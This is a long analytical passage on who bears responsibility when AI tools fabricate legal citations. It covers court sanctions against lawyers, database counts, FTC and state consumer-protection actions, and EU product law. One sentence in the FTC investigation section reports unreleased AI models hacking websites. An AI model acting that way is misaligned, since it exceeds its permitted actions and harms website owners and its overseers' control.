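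The court wrote that lawyers must know how a tool can introduce errors "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers", and cited the study of legal tools by Magesh and colleagues. Howe's filing contained false quotations from real authorities rather than invented cases, but the court wrote that this did "not absolve him".

### Penalties for general and legal tools

*Lacey v. State Farm* is harder to classify because the lawyers used both general and legal tools. According to Charlotin, they used CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini to prepare an outline for a brief in a California insurance case. Colleagues at two law firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, put the outline's contents into the brief, and nobody checked them. A special master, a court-appointed official handling part of the case, flagged two problems. The lawyers filed a corrected version without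 mentioning AI, but it still contained six hallucinations.

In May 2025 the special master struck every version of the brief and denied the access to evidence that it requested. The two firms had to pay $31,100, of which $26,100 reimbursed State Farm for the special master's costs and $5,000 went towards its lawyers' fees. The individual lawyers were not penalized because they eventually admitted what had happened. The special master found it "scary" that the false material had nearly entered a court order, and penalized the episode as a whole without dividing the blame between Gemini and the Westlaw products.

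In *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit fined Heather Hersh $2,500 in February 2026. Hersh's reply brief contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements of law or fact. When the court asked for an explanation, Hersh first claimed to have relied on publicly available versions of the cases and did not mention AI. Under further questioning, Hersh named six sources, including Casetext and vLex, and admitted using AI, but only to organize and shorten the text.

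The judges didn't believe Hersh's explanation. They searched the free databases Hersh had named and found none of the false quotations. They pointed out that Casetext and vLex are generative AI products, so if either had produced the quotations, describing the source as publicly available case texts was misleading. Naming legal products didn't help Hersh, and Elrod wrote that the court would probably have imposed a lesser penalty if Hersh had been more forthcoming.

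UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a milder response from the Seventh Circuit. In a bankruptcy appeal, a creditor's brief contained what Judge Hamilton, dissenting, called "an astonishing number" of erroneous and hallucinated citations. The majority only reminded the lawyer to "exercise care and diligence". Hamilton wanted sanctions and noted that the court had imposed them in other recent AI cases.

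| Case | Tool | False material | Response to the court | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata* | ChatGPT | Seven nonexistent cases | Misleading | $5,000 |
| *Lacey* | CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Gemini | Two invented cases and four false quotations | Undisclosed corrections, then admission | $31,100, paid by the firms |
| *Fletcher* | AI use admitted; the tool responsible is uncertain | 16 false quotations and five other misstatements | Evasive | $2,500 |
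| *Farris* | CoCounsel | Three false quotations and two misstated decisions | Prompt admission | Removed, unpaid and referred for discipline |

The amounts don't correspond to the type of tool. The amount in *Lacey* was high largely because the special master's time was expensive, and *Farris* involved public money and a defendant who couldn't choose another lawyer. Charlotin lists four decisions from three days in May 2026 in which the penalties varied similarly. One lawyer who had used Fastcase, a legal research service, was fined $2,000, while another who had used both Fastcase and Google's AI was admonished. Of two lawyers who had used ChatGPT, one received no penalty, and the other was removed from the case, barred from the court for six months and referred to the bar.

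Concealment seems to matter more than the type of tool. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, lawyers deleted fake citations but kept the statements of law they had supported. The court called this a cover-up. The sanctions totaled $110,204, the largest figure Vaquill found for a case involving a US lawyer. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026), the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It wrote that lesser penalties might have been enough if the lawyers had disclosed their use of AI and apologized when they asked to correct the filing.

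### Whether a legal brand can reduce fault

*Flowz Digital v. Dalal* came close to testing whether a lawyer is less at fault when the tool is marketed for legal work. A California federal court had asked the lawyer about one fabricated case and two misrepresented ones. According to Charlotin, the lawyer had used Lexis+ AI and replied that LexisNexis marketed it as providing "hallucination-free legal citations". The parties then jointly dismissed the case, leaving only the court's order to explain the citations. In none of the decisions described here did a court find a lawyer less at fault because the tool was sold as a legal product.

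The defence has some basis, because Rule 11 requires a *reasonable* inquiry, and lawyers reasonably rely on specialist services, such as citators, every day. Formal Opinion 512 of the American Bar Association (ABA), the main US lawyers' organization, also advises that the amount of checking needed will depend on the AI tool and the task. A firm could therefore reasonably check a tested tool's summary of a contract less closely than a new chatbot's.

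The argument is much weaker for citations in a brief. Opening the case and searching for the quoted words takes a few minutes, and a lawyer with CoCounsel usually has Westlaw too. Westlaw, which CoCounsel's maker also sells, could have exposed the false quotations in *Farris*. A more reliable tool makes an error less likely, but it doesn't make the check harder or the error less damaging to the other side.

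Marketing a tool for legal work might still affect the size of a penalty. Lawyers who believed a maker's specific promise seem less reckless than lawyers who ignored a chatbot's warning about errors. But that excuse weakens as more cases are published. By February 2026, the Fifth Circuit considered it too late for any lawyer to claim ignorance of the risks.

### People without lawyers

Rule 11 also applies to people who represent themselves. If the injured passenger files a brief citing *Varghese*, the passenger is responsible for the citation even though no licensed professional has read it. But judges often consider lack of training when they set a penalty. Charlotin lists 24 US decisions about self-represented litigants for late May 2026. Of these, 13 ended in a warning or admonishment, and only two in a fine, of $100 and $1,000.

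Leniency towards the user doesn't give the other side back the time it spent on false citations. In *Simpson v. Hung Long Enterprises*, a dispute before a Canadian tribunal, Ms Simpson cited four nonexistent cases. The opposing business owner, also without a lawyer, spent time trying to make sense of them. The tribunal accepted that Simpson hadn't known the cases were false but found her reckless about their accuracy, and awarded the business 500 Canadian dollars for the wasted time.

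Lawyers and lay people must both file real citations, but courts expect lawyers to be better at checking them and punish failures accordingly. This difference depends on the user's role, not the product's. A standard based on marketing could tolerate more fabrication from a casual chatbot, even though a lay person using one may most need the product to prevent it.

### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, began his database in April 2025 because he found little data on how often hallucinations reached courts. It had 2,334 cases from around the world by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The database usually includes a case only if a court or tribunal found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. Many entries record only a warning, so the total isn't a count of sanctions.

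Vaquill downloaded the data on 12 October 2026, two days after Charlotin had last updated it, and counted the US decisions involving lawyers by year.

| Year | US decisions involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to 10 October | 361 |

Adding one undated entry brings the count to 587. Another 885 US entries, about 59% of the US total of 1,492, involve only self-represented litigants. Courts flagged a professional sanction in 116 of the lawyer entries. There is a dollar figure for 158 entries, some of which also have a professional sanction, and the median is $3,000.

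The number of recorded cases fell during 2026, which the yearly table doesn't show. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. He largely credits better models and tools. That is plausible, but Liu and colleagues found in tests that GPT-5.1 invented more cases than GPT-4o. The errors may also have become harder to spot. Elrod observes that they are now often false quotations from real cases or false claims about them.

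The fall is probably smaller than it looks, because many decisions seem to enter the database weeks or months after a court issues them. Vaquill's figures imply about 225 US lawyer decisions by the end of 2025 and about nine a week after that, or roughly 290 by mid-February 2026. The Fifth Circuit found only 239 in the database at that point, although the two counts may use slightly different definitions.

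### What the record says about each tool

Most decisions don't identify the tool. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, found a named tool in 34 of 114 US cases involving lawyers up to October 2025. A year later, Vaquill found a named tool in 117 of 587. The later count probably includes most of the earlier cases, and some cases involved several tools.

| Tool | Named by October 2025 | Named by October 2026 |
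|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT or another GPT model | 18 | About 57 |
| Claude | 5 | 14 |
| Copilot | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini | 3 | 5 |
| Products sold to lawyers | About 11 | About 30 to 40 |

In both counts, GPT models account for about half of the cases with a named tool, and legal products for roughly a quarter to a third. As with false references in journals, these shares can't show which product is more accurate, because nobody knows how many citations lawyers took from each.

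Cases that name the tool are also an unusual sample. The judges in *Farris* identified CoCounsel because the lawyer left its name on the file and they asked about it. An embarrassed lawyer might prefer to name a respected legal product, or no product. Law360's *Attorneys Blame Legal AI Vendors As Hallucinations Increase* reports that lawyers increasingly name specific legal tools in court, which could raise these products' share of these cases even if they fail no more often than before.

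The users differ as well. Pfefferkorn found that half of the firms involved were solo practices and another 40% had between two and 25 lawyers. Small firms have fewer people to check a brief and may be less able to afford a specialist service. A high count for a cheap chatbot could therefore be partly due to how little time its users had to check.

### Errors that never become a decision

A false citation enters the database only if somebody notices it and a court then discusses it in writing. The database therefore misses errors in advice letters and contracts, in cases that settle early, and in filings where the judge ignores a bad citation. In July 2025, Charlotin suspected there were "many, many, many more" cases than the database held (MPR News, 2025).

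Judges can also miss fabrications or introduce their own. Charlotin lists both a lawyer and a judge as sources of the hallucinated material in *H. C. v. Contreras*, a California case reversed on appeal in May 2026. Without the appeal, the material might never have been discovered.

Charlotin now thinks there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". Clio, which sells software to law firms, makes a similar point in *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*. It compares some 955 documented US cases with the about 40 million filed since the start of 2023, a rate of roughly one in 41,000.

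That figure is a minimum for how often hallucinations reach court and does not measure how reliable AI tools are. Most of the 40 million cases may have involved no AI, and nobody checked every citation in the rest. The number of filings written with AI would be a more useful denominator. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, cites two studies that flagged AI-written text in over 18% of filings by self-represented litigants, but the number of false citations in those filings is unknown.

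### Claims against the makers

Lawyers may blame a vendor when answering a judge, but there is little sign so far that sanctioned lawyers or their clients are suing vendors. The median penalty is $3,000, and most penalties are too small to justify a lawsuit against a large company. A lawyer who sued would also have to explain why the vendor, and not the person who failed to check the citations, caused the loss.

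The most relevant case involves Graciela Dela Torre, who settled a disability-insurance claim with her insurer, Nippon, in January 2024. A year later, her lawyer told her that the settlement prevented her from reopening the claim. Nippon's complaint (2026) alleges that ChatGPT then encouraged and helped her to try anyway. In a second lawsuit, she filed 44 motions and other requests with ChatGPT's help, according to the Daily Journal. One of them cited *Carr v. Gateway, Inc.*, which Nippon says doesn't exist.

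Nippon is suing OpenAI in federal court in Chicago for interfering with the settlement contract, practising law without a licence and assisting an abuse of the courts. It wants $300,000 in compensation, $10 million in punitive damages and an order barring OpenAI from giving legal assistance in Illinois. The invented case is a small part of the suit. Nippon mainly complains that it had to respond to a dispute that was already settled, so it could win without the court setting a standard for false citations.

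The licensing claim depends on what ChatGPT is. In May 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that ChatGPT isn't a lawyer and doesn't practise law (The Law Reporters, *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*, 2026). Kalish points out that Illinois has a 1917 law against corporations providing legal services, which seems the obvious fit, but that Nippon relied on an older law written for unlicensed individuals. The case was still pending in October 2026.

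OpenAI's argument would be harder to make for a product advertised to the public as a lawyer, such as DoNotPay's "robot lawyer". The maker of a tool sold only to law firms could instead argue that its customers are licensed professionals with a duty to check citations. Each ruling that a lawyer must verify every citation strengthens that defence, even when the maker's product produced the false citation.

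## How consumer and product law tie the standard to the advertised purpose

Consumer regulators look first at how a company advertised its tool, which judges have paid little attention to when penalizing lawyers for false citations. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer regulator, enforces a ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. The ban doesn't limit how often an assistant may fabricate, but the FTC can act when a company promises more than it can support. A company that advertises its assistant as a legal researcher therefore takes on duties it could avoid by advertising it as a chatbot.

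### When an advertising claim is deceptive

The FTC (1983) set out its approach in a policy statement on deception, and the FTC (1984) followed with a statement on the evidence advertisers need. Together they lead to three questions about any claim:

1. What would a reasonable consumer take it to mean, and is that meaning misleading?
2. Is it likely to affect what the consumer buys or does?
3. Did the seller have good evidence for it before publishing it?

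A claim that misleads people on a point that matters to them is deceptive. A factual claim published without evidence also breaks the law, even if it later proves true, although the FTC may decide not to sue in that case.

The FTC decides what a claim means by looking at the whole advertisement and its audience. It judges a drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know, and it considers that terminally ill people are more susceptible to exaggerated promises of a cure. A seller isn't responsible for outlandish readings, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But if reasonable people could read a claim in two ways and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. "Finds the cases you need" might therefore be acceptable in a magazine for lawyers, who know to check a list of cases, but deceptive on a billboard seen by the injured passenger.

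The FTC also takes the view that selling a product implies it is fit for the purposes it is sold for. The marketed role therefore matters under deception law even when the advertising gives no accuracy figure.

The second question is usually easy to answer because the FTC presumes that express claims matter to buyers, and usually presumes the same of information about a product's purpose, safety or effectiveness. It doesn't have to show that the claim misled anyone.

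The evidence required for a claim is called substantiation. An advertiser that writes "tests prove" needs those tests. For other claims, the amount of evidence required depends on the type of claim, the product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of gathering evidence and what experts consider reasonable. The harm of a false claim plays much the same role as the error penalty, L, in setting a confidence threshold. But the FTC applies this requirement to the advertisement, not to each answer, so a company could substantiate a claim of 99% accuracy for a product that fabricates 1% of its citations.

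### The robot lawyer

DoNotPay began in 2015 as a chatbot for contesting traffic tickets and later offered help with many other legal problems. It advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". According to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*, it also claimed that customers could sue for assault without a lawyer and that it could "generate perfectly valid legal documents". Its website credited the *Los Angeles Times* with praise that the FTC traced to a high-school student's opinion piece on a site for user-written content.

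In September 2024 the FTC accused DoNotPay of deceptive advertising. It alleged that the company had never tested whether its "AI lawyer" performed at the level of a human lawyer, and had not hired or retained any lawyers to check the service's quality and accuracy. In the complaint, which Techdirt quotes, the FTC also alleged that the service connected to ChatGPT and that DoNotPay hadn't trained any of its technology on a comprehensive, current collection of US law.

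The three questions are easy to apply to DoNotPay. A reasonable person would understand "robot lawyer" to mean something that can do at least some of a lawyer's work competently, and would probably choose the subscription over a lawyer for that reason. DoNotPay had no tests to support that claim. The FTC could rely on this lack of evidence, so it didn't need to count the errors in DoNotPay's documents.

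DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations. It agreed to pay $193,000 and to tell people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the settlement. At the subscription price of $36 for two months, the payment equals about 900 one-year subscriptions. The company said the complaint concerned a few hundred customers and services it had long discontinued.

The restriction on future claims may matter more than the money. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment*, DoNotPay can claim that an internet-enabled product operates like a lawyer or any other professional only if the claim isn't misleading and the company has reliable evidence for it. It therefore couldn't relaunch the service as a robot accountant without testing it. The commissioners approved the order 5–0 in January 2025, and it generally lasts 20 years.

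Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to add requirements to its DoNotPay order. The Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted clear disclaimers about inaccurate legal advice, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy wanted audits before and after release. The FTC (2025) rejected both requests, replying that the order already required evidence meeting the standards of the relevant field. DoNotPay may therefore sell a legal product that makes mistakes, as long as it describes the product accurately.

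Buyers still learn something when sellers must have evidence for their claims, because the product can be compared with lawyers. A test like Vals's could support a claim about legal research, but not the term "robot lawyer", which also suggests advising and representing clients.

Private plaintiffs had less success against DoNotPay. A judge dismissed a law firm's suit over unlicensed legal practice because DoNotPay hadn't harmed the firm, and a customer who complained of "poorly or inaccurately drafted" documents settled in June 2024. The FTC can act without finding a customer who lost money, so deception law is better suited to small harms spread over many people.

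### Advertised accuracy figures

A stated error rate is easier to test than an advertised role. Workado sold a detector for AI-written text and claimed it was more than 98% accurate across many kinds of text. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) alleges that the underlying model correctly classified AI-written text outside academia only about 53% of the time.

The product's purpose was central to the FTC's case against Workado. The agency alleged that the model had been developed to classify academic writing, while Workado's customers submitted marketing copy. Good results on student essays therefore couldn't support the claim. The same reasoning would apply to a company that tested its assistant on contract questions and advertised it for immigration law.

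The FTC approved the final order against Workado 3–0. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit gives the date as 28 August 2025. The order requires Workado to have reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work, keep that evidence and notify eligible customers, but it doesn't require Workado to improve the detector.

Texas has settled a case about AI fabrication. Pieces Technologies sold software that summarized patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. At least four major Texas hospitals gave the company patient data. *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024) called the company's accuracy figures "likely inaccurate" but gave no rate of its own.

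Such a low rate takes a lot of evidence to support. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 100,000, the chance of checking n randomly chosen summaries and finding no severe hallucination would be

(1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ

A company relying only on checks of sampled summaries would have to review about 300,000 without finding a severe hallucination before it could claim, with 95% confidence, a rate below 1 in 100,000. A company advertising a legal tool with fewer than 1 false citation in 100 would have to check about 300 citations and find none false. Reviewers would also have to catch every error, and the sample would have to resemble what customers ask.

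Even a well-supported hallucination rate can mean different things depending on how it is defined. "Severe" could cover only mistakes likely to injure a patient, or anything that changes a diagnosis, and the rate could be per summary or per statement. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, Pieces must clearly explain what its metrics mean or have an independent auditor substantiate them. It also agreed to ensure hospital staff understand how far to rely on its products. Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and had stated its hallucination rate accurately. The case ended in a voluntary agreement, without a court ruling.

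The FTC's rule on double meanings would also be a problem for LexisNexis's "hallucination-free" slogan. The company says it promises only that each link leads to a real document, but a reasonable lawyer might take the slogan to mean that the cited case supports the answer. The lawyer in *Flowz Digital* quoted the slogan to the court, but he or she was facing a penalty, so this is weak evidence of how most lawyers read it. A survey of lawyers would be better evidence, and the FTC accepts surveys for this purpose.

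### Italy's warnings about hallucinations

Italy's competition authority has dealt with companies that said too little about errors. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had shown users a notice that its answers were "for reference only", with no Italian translation. In December 2025 the authority closed its investigation after the company offered several commitments. As GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, explains, DeepSeek agreed to:

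- show a permanent Italian notice below the box where users type, telling them to verify every answer
- add another notice inside the conversation when a question concerns a sensitive subject, such as law, medicine or money
- translate its terms and conditions into Italian
- reduce hallucinations through better training data, further training and access to outside sources.

The extra notice depends on the question asked, not on how DeepSeek markets the product. The injured passenger would see it when asking a general chatbot about suing an airline, even though nobody sold the chatbot as a legal tool. But the same notice appears on correct and false legal answers. Judging by the banners Ibrahim and colleagues tested, these notices may do little to change people's behavior.

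The Italian Competition Authority (2026) closed similar cases against Mistral, a French developer, and NOVA AI, an app that gives access to several chatbots. All three companies agreed to permanent warnings, and the authority closed the cases without finding that any of them had broken the law. Only DeepSeek agreed to invest in reducing hallucinations. NOVA AI also agreed to tell customers that it only provides a single interface to other chatbots and doesn't combine or process their answers.

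The DeepSeek case also shows how hard it can be to classify a general assistant. Italy's communications authority thought DeepSeek might count as an online intermediary, as a search engine can, under a separate EU law. The competition authority disagreed, partly because users can switch off DeepSeek's search feature.

### The 2026 investigations and lawsuits

On 14 October 2026, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents, a type of civil subpoena. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed the agency was looking for possible consumer protection violations. Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials.

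The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The agency also sent demands to people at other AI companies but didn't name them. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design.

These demands gather evidence before any lawsuit and don't accuse either company of deception. The reports concentrate on safety incidents, such as unreleased models hacking websites, rather than invented facts. The request for marketing materials could still lead the FTC to compare accuracy claims with the evidence behind them. The public might not hear about any such review for some time, because the FTC said in its 1984 statement that it expected to rarely publicize substantiation investigations before they end.

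State attorneys general have gone further and sued. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. The suit's ten counts include deceptive practices, negligence and strict liability, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Most of the alleged harms concern violence, suicide and children, but the state also alleges that misrepresentations about ChatGPT led to the "public humiliation" of professionals, which may refer to lawyers who cited invented cases in court filings. Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence* reports a further allegation that ChatGPT gives dubious medical, legal and accounting information.

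Eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI broke consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and pretends to be compassionate. The Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans* focuses on claims about safety. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules.

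California sued in November, accusing OpenAI of deceptive safety claims and of developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). These allegations focus on safety, so a win for the states might do little to settle how accurate a general chatbot has to be. The claims about medical advice come closest to that question, since a court would have to decide what OpenAI led people to expect from ChatGPT's answers.

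### Duties that follow a declared purpose

Deception law deals with what a seller tells the public, while sales and product laws can impose duties based on the use a product is sold or bought for.

Almost every U.S. state has adopted the sales article of the Uniform Commercial Code, which gives buyers two implied warranties, or promises that the law adds to a sale. Goods from a regular dealer must be fit for their ordinary purposes. If the seller also has reason to know that the buyer needs the goods for a particular purpose and is relying on the seller's judgment, they must be fit for that purpose too. In an example from the Code's official commentary, ordinary shoes need only be suitable for walking, but a seller who knows that the customer wants to climb mountains may also be promising that the shoes are fit for climbing.

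Suppose a law firm tells a software company that it needs a tool to find current case law and asks which product to buy. If the company recommends one without a case database, it may break this warranty even if the product's web page makes only modest claims. The promise arises from a conversation with one buyer, who can enforce it, whereas the FTC infers a claim of fitness from how a company sells a product to everybody. The main difficulty is that the article covers goods. It is unsettled whether it also covers an assistant used over the internet, and courts may treat a subscription as a service.

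The European Union's AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, as specified in the provider's instructions, technical documents, and promotional or sales materials and statements. A sales page can therefore help determine which rules apply.

The Act generally treats a system as high-risk if its provider intends it to help judges research and interpret facts or law, or apply the law to a case, or intends it for similar uses in arbitration and other forms of dispute resolution. It doesn't list research tools for lawyers, so most advertising aimed at lawyers doesn't bring a tool into this category. If the same software gave *Varghese* to a lawyer and a judge, only the version intended for the judge would come under the rules for high-risk systems. Those rules require a level of accuracy appropriate to the intended purpose and require the instructions to state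 it, but they don't set an error rate.

Most of the high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until no later than December 2027 for AI used in settings such as courts, and no later than August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The proposal kept the definition of intended purpose.

Medical-device law has worked this way for much longer. In both the EU and the United States, software can count as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. In the EU, the intended purpose depends on the maker's labels, instructions and promotional claims, among other things. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looks for "objective intent", which it can infer from advertising, statements by company representatives, the product's design or the circumstances of its sale.

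US law also treats software for doctors differently from software for patients. Some software that makes recommendations to health professionals doesn't count as a medical device if the professionals can independently review the basis for each recommendation and don't have to rely mainly on the software. Software that gives the same recommendation directly to a patient doesn't qualify for this exemption. Here the law is stricter with the product for the general public because its users are less able to check the answer.

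The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes clear that software is a product, and lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts must consider how the maker presents it, how people can reasonably be expected to use it, and the needs of its intended users.

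This could raise the standard for a health adviser above that for a general chatbot, but the directive compensates only for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and certain damage to property or data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so an invented drug dose might lead to compensation, but financial losses from an invented legal precedent wouldn't.

The directive's introductory text also excludes information from the definition of a product. A newspaper once told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a skin reaction. In 2021 the EU's highest court held, under the previous directive, that the false advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. An AI company could argue that a false answer is information in the same sense. An injured user could reply that producing answers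 is what the software does, so a dangerous answer is a malfunction.

### One model sold in three ways

Suppose a company sells the same model under three names. It advertises one as a drafting aid that turns notes into clear prose, one as a legal research tool that finds cases to support an argument, and one as an entertainment app that offers witty conversation. A user of each product asks for a case about airline liability, and all three products give the fabricated case *Varghese*.

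| | Drafting aid | Legal researcher | Entertainment app |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the advertising promises | Clear writing from the user's notes | Real cases that support the argument | Enjoyable conversation |
| Evidence the company needs in advance | Tests of its writing | Tests of whether the cases exist and support the argument | None about accuracy, unless the advertising suggests advice |
| US fitness warranty, if sales law applies | Only if the seller had reason to know that the buyer relied on it to supply cases | Likely, if the buyer relied on the seller's judgment | Unlikely |
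| High-risk under the EU AI Act | No | Only if intended for judges or for settling disputes | No |
| EU product liability for a lost lawsuit | No | No | No |

The same false answer creates very different legal risks for the company depending on how it marketed the product. A tool sold for legal research has failed at its advertised task when it fabricates an answer. One fabrication doesn't prove the advertising deceptive, but frequent fabrications would contradict it, and a lack of testing would be enough for the FTC to act. A drafting aid is harder to classify. If its advertising shows a finished legal brief with footnotes, customers could reasonably expect the footnotes to be real.

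The entertainment app has few duties about accuracy. The EU AI Act requires the company to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious, but that duty applies to all three products. If the injured passenger uses the app and loses months preparing a case around *Varghese*, they may have no advertising promise about legal answers to rely on, and the directive doesn't cover the financial loss. The user least able to check answers therefore gets the least protection from the laws described here.

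The result could change if each of the three products made up a "safe" dose of a drug and a user was injured by taking it. In the EU, a court would consider how the company presented the product and whether it could reasonably have foreseen that someone would use it this way. An "entertainment" label would help the company's case, but evidence that thousands of users ask the app about medicines would weaken it.

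### Whether modest advertising or a disclaimer protects the maker

A company that markets its product modestly can avoid many of these duties, which gives it a reason not to call an untested chatbot a lawyer. But the modest description has to match the rest of the marketing. If a product is named "Assistant" but its videos show people winning lawsuits, the FTC can judge it by the videos. The "entertainment" clause in Microsoft's 2023 terms for Bing's chat service would have faced the same problem.

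The FTC looks for evidence that predates the claim, and the fitness warranty depends on what the seller had reason to know at the time of the sale, so a company can't change either by narrowing the product's purpose after a bad test. In the dispute over Ask Practical Law AI, the useful evidence would have been what Thomson Reuters had told customers before the Stanford study.

Disclaimers of accuracy work in some areas of law and not in others. Under US sales law, a seller can usually exclude the fitness warranty with a conspicuous written notice, but can't readily use a general disclaimer to take back a specific promise, such as a stated error rate. In deception cases, the FTC warns that fine print may not correct a misleading headline and that standard disclaimers may not cure a deceptive message. The EU directive limits disclaimers most, since a company can't exclude liability to an injured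 person by contract and a warning doesn't by itself make a defective product safe.

*Walters v. OpenAI* is the best-known case in which warnings helped a developer. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. In May 2025 a Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI on three grounds:

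- A reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact. Riehl had seen warnings that ChatGPT can be wrong, had access to the real complaint and soon worked out that the answer was false.
- Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault. The court pointed to its efforts to reduce errors and its warnings to users.
- Walters hadn't suffered any damage that the law would compensate.

This decision supports disclaimers less than it may seem to. The warnings mattered partly because Riehl didn't believe the answer. The injured passenger might see the same warning and still believe *Varghese* was a real case. Walters was also the subject of the answer, not a customer who had relied on it. And other courts don't have to follow a trial court's decision.

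In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a customer did rely on a chatbot. In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares. It said customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied, but the airline refused because its actual policy didn't allow claims after travel. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

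The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another, so the link didn't protect the company when its chatbot misstated the policy.

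The marketed role helps explain the different results. Air Canada offered its chatbot to customers for information about its own services, and could easily have known the right answer. OpenAI offered ChatGPT as a general tool that could discuss almost anyone, and warned that it made mistakes. But the two cases also involved different claims, countries and readers. An airline would have a better defence if its chatbot displayed a warning and the customer doubted the answer. If OpenAI advertised ChatGPT for checking people's criminal records, a general warning would be a weaker defence.

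### Chatbots that claim a licence

Some US states have outlawed one type of fabrication almost regardless of how a company describes its product. California's AB 489, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars companies from using words in an AI system's advertising or functions that suggest the system holds a health-care licence or that a licensed person is providing its advice. State licensing boards can enforce the law.

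The reference to functions matters because it covers the conversation as well as the advertising. Describing the companion app everywhere as entertainment would be no defence if its "Dr Mira" character claimed to be a licensed therapist when a user sincerely asked. It is less clear how the law would treat the same claim in a scene the user had written as fiction.

A 2025 Nevada law bars AI providers from claiming that their systems can provide professional mental or behavioural health care. An Illinois law passed the same year bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with penalties of up to $10,000 for each violation. Because the Illinois law restricts the service itself, companies can't comply with it just by advertising more honestly.

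Older laws against practising a profession without a licence may also apply. Nippon makes this argument against OpenAI over legal work, and in July 2026 a Florida man brought a similar claim about medicine. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026), he alleges that ChatGPT's advice nearly killed him and accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence and failing to protect people seeking health advice.

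California's law regulates claims to hold a credential and leaves the accuracy of the advice to other rules. The company may have broken this law if Mira claims a licence, even if she then correctly tells a user not to stop an antidepressant suddenly. It probably hasn't if she says she is only software and then invents a safe dose, although that advice is far more dangerous.

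## The case for one standard, for standards by role and for standards by question

A company that sells a chatbot as entertainment has few legal duties about accuracy, even if people rely on it for legal or medical answers. People disagree about whether it should have more. One view is that every product should meet the same standard. Another is that the standard should depend on the marketed role, so that the maker of a legal research tool owes its users more care than the maker of a companion app. A third is that the standard should depend on how much harm a wrong answer to the question could do, whatever the product.

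The confidence thresholds below are only illustrations, but they show where the three views disagree.

| Request | One standard | Standard by role | Standard by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film trivia, asked of a chatbot | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Film trivia, asked of a legal tool | 75% | 90% | 50% |
| A case for a court filing, asked of a chatbot | 75% | 50% | 90% |
| A case for a court filing, asked of a legal tool | 75% | 90% | 90% |

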